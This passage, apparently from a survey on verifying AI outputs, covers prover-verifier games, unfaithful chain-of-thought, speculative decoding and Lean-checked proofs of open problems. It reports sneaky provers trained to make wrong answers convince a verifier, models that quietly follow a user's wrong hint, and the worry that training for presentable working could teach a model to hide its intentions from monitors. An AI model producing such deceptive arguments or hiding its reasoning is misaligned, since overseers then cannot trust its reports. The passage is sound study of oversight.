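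Later verifiers were also harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack them, the provers generally needed more training to succeed. But the method worked only for a middle range of verifier sizes. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive text. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Poorly chosen training settings might explain both failures.

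### Human checkers and the legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were usually right.

They then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution from both provers, and collected about 16,000 judgements. As training for correctness continued, the contractors became slower and less accurate. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check matters most. With the helpful prover, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, this prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had trained on human-written mathematics.

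Training against a small model therefore also made solutions easier for people to check, at least on this kind of problem. Solutions that fool the verifier may also fool people, but the evidence for this is weaker. The contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but this was a pilot study in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the drop.

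The helpful prover was more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy in return for checkable answers is the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the prover trained only for correctness.

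At those rates, the legible model makes 40 errors in every 100 answers and the other model makes 20. If the system blocks every answer the checker rejects, fewer errors get through with the legible model only if its blind-spot rate is less than half the other model's. That is plausible when the other model's solutions are unintelligible. But the system would still have about twice as many wrong answers to block or replace, which costs money.

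Something like the tax also appears in models that nobody trained to be legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether two weak models could finish a problem when given the first part of a stronger model's reasoning. Across 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, the more accurate models tended to help the weak ones less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in how much it helped. However, a model can be both accurate and easy to follow, since Kimi-K2-Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and helped the weak models most.

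### A separate translator

The tax may arise because the prover has to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier checks. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and training another to turn its working into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system.

Two of the game's three roles are a *solver*, $s$, and a *translator*, $\tau$. The solver is first trained only to get right answers, and is then left unchanged. The translator receives the problem and the solver's full working, and rewrites the working.

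- The faithful translator keeps the solver's final answer and presents it in a way that the verifier will accept.
- The sneaky translator sees the true answer as well as the solver's working, and argues for a different answer.
- The verifier, $v$, reads the problem and a rewritten solution, and estimates the probability that the answer is right.

For a problem $x$ with true answer $y$, let $a(z)$ be the final answer in a text $z$. Kim and Lee want the system to have three properties.

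- *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts the translator's solution whenever its answer is right: if $a(\tau(s(x))) = y$, then $v(x, \tau(s(x))) = 1$.
- *Soundness* means that no text can make the verifier accept a wrong answer: for every $z$ with $a(z) \neq y$, $v(x, z) = 0$.
- *Faithfulness* means that the translator never changes the solver's answer: $a(\tau(s(x))) = a(s(x))$.

In the 2024 version, completeness also required the prover to be right on every problem. Kim and Lee drop this requirement because a model can fail on some problems and still give checkable solutions to others.

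The theorem assumes that the verifier commits to a way of judging and the translators then respond as well as they can. It states that the game is in equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing, exactly when all three properties hold. If the verifier would accept some argument for a wrong answer, the sneaky translator could gain by using it, so the game would not be in equilibrium. A translator that changed the solver's answer could also gain by keeping that answer, because the rules reward any text that fits the translator's role more than any text that doesn't.

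At equilibrium, the verifier would accept all the solver's right answers and reject all its wrong ones, giving a blind-spot rate of zero. But the theorem doesn't show that training will reach this equilibrium, and its proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available. A perfect verifier could recognise a right answer without any argument, so a translator that wrote only the answer would satisfy all three conditions, and the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee readable solutions. In practice, the verifier's weakness must be what pushes the translator to explain, and the theorem doesn't model that weakness.

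When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator must keep the wrong answer, and the theoretical game rewards it for convincing the verifier. The reward used in training is meant to correct this by penalising convincing versions of wrong answers, but versions that score below average get a fixed penalty of −2. Training compares only four versions of each solution, so none can score more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. The most convincing version of a wrong answer therefore loses at most about 1.7, while an unconvincing one loses 2, so the translator still does better by making a wrong answer somewhat convincing.

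### Accuracy after translation

Kim and Lee used small, old models, with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) as the solver and translator and Qwen2 (1.5 billion) as the verifier. They measured accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by the translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, their version of the 2024 method | 22.3% |

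The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. The single prover did much worse, but the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of separating the two jobs, because the single prover had to write its readable solution straight away, whereas the translator started from finished working. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of reasoning before the proof could be another main cause of the tax. Their system also writes every solution twice, though a gate could limit translation to selected answers.

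The accuracy figures don't show that the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, and they report no blind-spot rate for the verifier. They observe that the translations generally became shorter and more structured during training, but a shorter solution can leave out something the reader needs.

In one of their examples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator stated that yesterday's number was 42, calculated today's as 126 and gave the answer as 168. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same two steps but gave 126. Both left out the addition, 42 + 126, which would show which answer is right. Every calculation they did include is correct, so a checker that tested only the calculations would pass both solutions.

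Saldivar and Slivinski require each step of a rewritten solution to give a reason that accounts for everything that changed since the previous step. A solution that went from "126 books today" to a total of 168 without stating the addition would fail. They instruct a general-purpose model to do the rewriting instead of training a translator.

### Justifying an answer and explaining its origin

Kim and Lee count the translator as faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, whereas "faithful" usually means that written reasoning reflects what led the model to its answer. They prompt the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. If the solver guessed 168, the translator could write a correct derivation of 168 and still count as faithful.

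For many purposes, a distilled model's missing steps may not matter. Someone can find a theorem by a lucky guess, and a valid proof still settles it, especially if a computer has checked the proof. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as being able to verify a solution, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it", and argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. On this view, the missing steps matter little if another model can construct a sound argument for the answer.

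A separate translator could also help with safety. Kirchner and colleagues worry that training a model to make its working presentable could teach it to hide its intentions. If the translator makes the working presentable instead, the solver doesn't need that training, and a separate monitor can read the solver's original working.

Hidden reasoning matters more when checking an argument doesn't settle everything the reader cares about. For example, every claim in an investment memo could pass a check even though the model would have recommended the company whatever the evidence. Knowing how a model reached an answer also helps predict what it will do next. A solver that gets the library problem right by a shortcut may fail on a problem where the shortcut doesn't work.

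The disagreement therefore depends on the task. A valid derivation is enough for someone who needs only the total number of books. For a recommendation or a forecast, several answers may be defensible, and a good argument for one of them doesn't explain why the model chose it.

Users of some commercial models already see a rewritten version of the model's reasoning instead of the original. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet out of their study because the companies' interfaces return only summaries of the models' reasoning.

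### When the steps no longer produce the answer

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways for a model to reason. In ordinary chain-of-thought, the model writes its reasoning in a single call. In *factored decomposition*, it splits the question into parts and answers each in a separate call that doesn't contain the original question. For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model gives the year for The Shins (1996) in one call and the year for Paramore (2004) in another, then compares them in a final call.

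They tested how much the answer depended on the written steps by planting a mistake in one step and letting the model continue from there. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer to see whether the model would follow the suggestion without mentioning it in its reasoning.

| Measure | Chain-of-thought | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 33.6% |
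| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 9.2 points |

Answering the parts separately made the final answer depend more on the written steps and less on the user's hint, but reduced accuracy by about four points. Two thirds of the planted mistakes still didn't change the answer. Some of these mistakes may have been irrelevant to the result, so the test gives only a rough measure of dependence. The experiment used just one model, from the Claude 1.3 generation, and four sets of questions.

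In a translator system, the solver finishes before the translator begins, so a mistake planted in the translation cannot change the solver's answer. Claim-by-claim checking also starts from a finished answer. In "IDA, Fast and Slow", by contrast, the slow process produces its answer by solving a tree of smaller problems.

### Whether written reasoning shows the computation

An operator could keep the solver's original working alongside the translation, but that working may not show how the model reached its answer either. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning through multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its activations partway through the reasoning. Another language model read the reasoning text up to the same point and reported an answer only if the text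 indicated one.

On a general-knowledge test, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, well before it appeared in the text. The models kept writing what looked like deliberation after they had apparently settled on an answer. On difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1's activations and text moved towards the answer at nearly the same rate. The average gap between the two rates over the reasoning was 0.012 on these questions and 0.417 on general knowledge. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.227 and 0.435, so its text lagged behind its activations even on the difficult questions.

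When Boppana and colleagues stopped models once a probe could confidently predict the answer, they saved up to 80% of the text on general knowledge questions and 30% on science questions, with similar accuracy. This suggests that much of the written reasoning on the easier questions was unnecessary, which the probe's predictions alone would not prove. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that a model's internal commitment to an answer aligned with the answer's appearance in the text on only 61.9% of steps, averaged over nine models.

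Training a model only for right answers can further weaken the connection between its reasoning and its answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of its reasoning. They tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning by cutting the text off at different points and measuring how much the probability of the final answer changed. They tested whether a reader could follow the reasoning by removing the answer from the text and giving the rest to another model, with and without the question. If that model gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

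After training, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell in 17. In some tasks, such as rearranging a table of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better, which suggests that those tasks didn't need written reasoning.

When the researchers also rewarded both of these properties in training, the model was as accurate as one trained only for right answers, and its answers depended more on reasoning that another model could follow. There was therefore no legibility tax in that experiment, although the puzzles were simple, and another model passing the test doesn't mean a person would understand the solution.

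Even when written steps do affect the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which ones matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two remarks about a possible mistake looked almost identical. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

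Du and colleagues then trained language models to pick out the influential steps from the text. These models did fairly well on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but on solutions that ended in a right one, they achieved only 10–20% of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. However, a step can be essential to an argument without being influential in this sense. If the model writing the solution would almost always have reached the right answer anyway, writing the step barely changes its chance of doing so, but a person checking whether the argument is valid still has to check that step.

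### Translating for a distilled model

The translator Kim and Lee trained started from the solver's full working. A distilled model may write only a final answer, such as "168", which leaves the translator no working to rewrite. The translator would then have to build an argument itself, using the answer as a hint, and for a hard problem this could take nearly as much skill as solving it. Kim and Lee did not test this case.

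A translator that has to keep the answer is also risky, because it must argue for wrong answers as well as right ones. It would be safer to let it report that it can't find a sound argument. Saldivar and Slivinski allow this, and their system withholds an answer if it can't produce a solution that passes every check. In their test on expert-level problems, it released 105 answers and withheld 80. The solver's original answer was wrong on 27.5% of the withheld problems, compared with 7.6% of the released ones.

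A failure to build an argument is therefore a useful warning, but refusing to answer whenever this happens withholds many correct answers. Of the 80 problems on which the system refused to answer, the solver had got 58 right. An operator could instead send these cases to a stronger model or a person.

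## Exact checks in text generation and mathematical proof

All the checkers described so far sometimes accept a wrong answer. A few tasks allow an exact check, in which a fixed rule, rather than a model's judgement, determines whether each part passes. One example is speculative decoding, which makes language models faster. Another is the computer checking of mathematical proofs, which became prominent in 2026 as AI systems began to solve famous open problems.

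### Testing a small model's guesses

A language model normally writes one token per run, and each run must wait for the previous one. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and a large target model tests all the guesses in one run. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias point out in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) that moving data through memory often limits a large model's speed more than arithmetic does, so testing several tokens together can take little longer than producing one.

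Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the draft model gives to a guessed token $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability that the target model gives it. The system keeps the token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

At the first rejection, the algorithm discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens to which the target model gives a higher probability, $p(x)$, than the draft model's $q(x)$. It samples these tokens in proportion to $p(x) - q(x)$. If the algorithm accepts every drafted token, the target model adds one more. Either way, each run of the target model produces at least one token.

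Suppose only two tokens are possible. The draft gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, while the target gives each 0.5. The system always keeps B, because the target rates it higher than the draft does. It keeps A with probability 0.5/0.7, or 5/7, and replaces a rejected A with B. The final probabilities are

$$P(A) = 0.7 \times \tfrac{5}{7} = 0.5, \qquad P(B) = 0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{2}{7} = 0.5.$$

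These match the target's probabilities exactly. The draft model proposes A too often and the rule rejects the excess, so a rejection doesn't mean A was a bad choice. Leviathan and colleagues prove that the probabilities match for any pair of models, so a poor draft model slows the system but doesn't change its output distribution.

In this example the system keeps 80% of the guesses. If the draft model guesses five tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, a run of the target produces on average

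$$\frac{1 - 0.8^{6}}{1 - 0.8} \approx 3.69 \text{ tokens}.$$

If the draft model takes negligible time to run, the system generates text 3.69 times as fast as the target model alone. The target evaluates six positions for every 3.69 tokens produced, so it does 63% more arithmetic. In tests with an 11-billion-parameter model, Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times.

The system in *Hybrid Verified Decoding* (Su, Majchrowski and colleagues, 2026) can copy a draft from earlier text or generate one with a draft model. To choose between them, it uses a small network, similar to a gate, that predicts how much of the copied text the target model would accept. Over 48 combinations of model and dataset, the system was on average 2.97 times as fast as the target model alone. A bad prediction wastes some time but doesn't let a wrong token through, because the target model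 still tests whichever draft the system picks.

The check in speculative decoding is exact because its standard is the target model's behaviour. If the target model tends to give the wrong date for the end of the Amazon investigation, the faster system gives the wrong date just as often. The reader still gets no list of claims or reasons, so speculative decoding does not make the text more legible.

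### How Lean checks a proof

In mathematics, an exact check can show that a statement is true. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small trusted part, the *kernel*, checks every inference against fixed rules of logic. A proof can also cite results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

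The kernel works like a decomposed checker with a strict combining rule, because it rejects a proof if any step is invalid. A fallible checker applying this rule would often reject a flawless memo, and a formal proof can have far more parts. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, published in November 2026, contains about 1.47 million definitions and theorems, including those it takes from the library. A checker that wrongly rejected one valid item in a million would reject the whole proof about 77% of the time. The strict rule is practical at this scale only because the kernel checks each step against fixed rules instead of estimating whether it looks right.

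### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture concerns whether a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of bits while reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer.

Earlier work had shown that after $T$ reads, the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most $2T$. An ordinary computer can try to estimate this probability by reading the bit with the most *influence*, which is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. It then substitutes the bit's value into the polynomial and repeats until the polynomial hardly varies.

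PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this small polynomial as an example:

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3.$$

Flipping $x_4$ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of $x_3$ is 0.01, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have 0.02 each. Before the computer reads anything, $f$ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If it reads $x_4$ and finds a 1, the range narrows to between 0.6 and 0.9.

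This method would need too many reads if a polynomial could vary a lot while every bit had only a tiny influence. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that this cannot happen. The proof shows that if a polynomial of degree $d$ varies by a fixed amount, some bit has an influence of at least roughly $1/d^6$, however many bits there are. A quantum computer is therefore at most polynomially faster at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.

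PSI's research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he does not yet understand the proof but believes it because Lean accepted it and because experts had read and understood it. Four of those experts, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, had already written an exposition.

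The certificate settles whether the theorem follows from Lean's axioms. Experts would once have needed a long time to establish this, and they could have been wrong. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about an earlier attempted proof of the conjecture that turned out to contain an error.

The certificate doesn't cover later claims about the theorem. After the announcement, one computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. As Aaronson explains, the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speed-up, which few researchers had expected to exist. It doesn't apply to Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers, because that algorithm's input has a repeating pattern and so is far from random.

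### What people still have to check

Someone has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, shows how easily the two can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its natural number type, which includes zero. This version is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

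Lean would reject any proof of that version because it is false. A mistake that leaves the statement true but weaker is more dangerous, since Lean would then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The formal statement can also be a different theorem altogether. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code covered the main result, though OpenAI had not said that it did so for every paper.

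How hard it is to check a statement depends on the definitions it uses. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of a particular function lie on one line, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the formal statement, which takes two lines and uses Mathlib's existing definitions. By contrast, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the hardest of these definitions.

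A certificate also does not show that a proof written in ordinary language is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a false proof of a true theorem, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at $x = 0$, where the polynomial is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. The formal proof was valid, but anyone who read the original would still have learned a false argument.

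Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In one step, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version uses five. They say only that the Lean code doesn't confirm the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

The kernel is software and can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of numbers, that Lean accepted in July 2026. The disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. A slightly outdated version of a second checker, nanoda, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. The developers issued a fix an hour after receiving the report.

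Lean now comes with a checker called con-leche, which has been proved never to accept a false theorem. Breitner (2026) describes how it came about in *Riemann con leche*. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler could still introduce an error. Lean therefore includes a version of the checker in a second programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same fault. Extra checkers are useful here for the same reason as in a panel of language models, but a Lean developer can find the exact fault in a checker, fix it and recheck old proofs.

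### Certified proofs that few people understand

Splitting a proof into steps that a computer can check doesn't make it readable. Suppose the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven, were given a proof of 17 million lines. At one line per second for eight hours a day, reading it would take about 590 days, and the reader might still not know why the hypothesis is true.

The AI-found proofs of late 2026 differed widely in how well people understood them soon after release.

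| Result | What people understood at the time |
|---|---|
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Experts had read the proof and written an exposition |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | The general strategy was clear, but the paper needed rewriting |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Almost nothing |
| Riemann hypothesis | First guesses about the methods, from Lean code alone |

Lean accepted all four. The Navier–Stokes result, by the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster with heavy use of AI, shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time with no outside force. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows one of the expected routes, building an approximate solution numerically and then showing rigorously that an exact solution exists nearby. He calls the paper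 "technically human-readable" but thinks it needs more work to become a proper written proof.

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The day after OpenAI released its proof, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood the proof itself. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

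This may not matter to someone who only needs the theorem, but mathematicians also use proofs to learn methods that work elsewhere. In September 2026, before Alpöge and Buckmaster published their result, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it "as a source of further advances". Engineers already simulate fluids well, so the answer alone would make little practical difference. If Tao is right, most of the problem's value lay in the ideas people would have developed while solving it, and a certificate cannot supply those.

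### Slow to find, quick to check

*VEX-Bench* found that fact-checking an article can cost 13 times as much as generating it. Formal proofs, however, usually take less time to check than to find. PSI's system needed more than two days to find its proof. Sutherland reports that con-leche checked the entire proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and that nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 threads.

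Checking is quick because the kernel doesn't have to search. The proof already contains every step or cites a theorem that supplies it. Writing a proof in that form used to be extremely slow. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Checking a proof that long still requires a large computer. According to Xena, an attempt to compile those lines ran out of memory, and compilation succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

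### When an exact check is possible

The checks in speculative decoding and Lean are exact for the same reasons. Both use a standard that is fully specified in advance, either as a set of probabilities or as a formal statement with rules of inference. The checker can test each part by calculation, using only information it already has. Passing every part also guarantees the result for the whole. If each token follows the target model's distribution, so does the full text, and if each inference is valid, the theorem follows from the axioms.

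Summaries come fairly close to allowing an exact check, because the checker has the source document. But nobody has an exact rule for when a sentence is faithful to its source, and Elicit's contractors often disagreed about which sentences were. A summary made of faithful sentences can also mislead if it leaves out an important qualification.

Advice depends on facts outside the text and on what the person wants. Whether someone should take a new job may depend on how they weigh salary against time with their family, and they may not know this themselves. A plan also depends on future events. Every step of a plan for moving house can look sensible, and the plan can still fail because the van breaks down.

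A program can check some parts of generated text exactly. It can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the source, that the figures in a budget add up, or that no two appointments overlap. An operator can use these tests where they apply and leave the rest to a fallible checker.

Developers can sometimes turn more of the task into a formal problem. A delivery company could supply a table of travel times and require every parcel to arrive by five o'clock, and a program could then check a schedule exactly. The result would be only as accurate as the table, and the requirement might omit something the company cares about, such as drivers' breaks. A person has to notice what is missing, as with the misstated version of Fermat's theorem. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can correctly resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, even though mathematicians try to be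 precise. Their result concerns all possible texts, so a program may still translate many of them well, but it cannot guarantee that a given translation captures what the writer meant.
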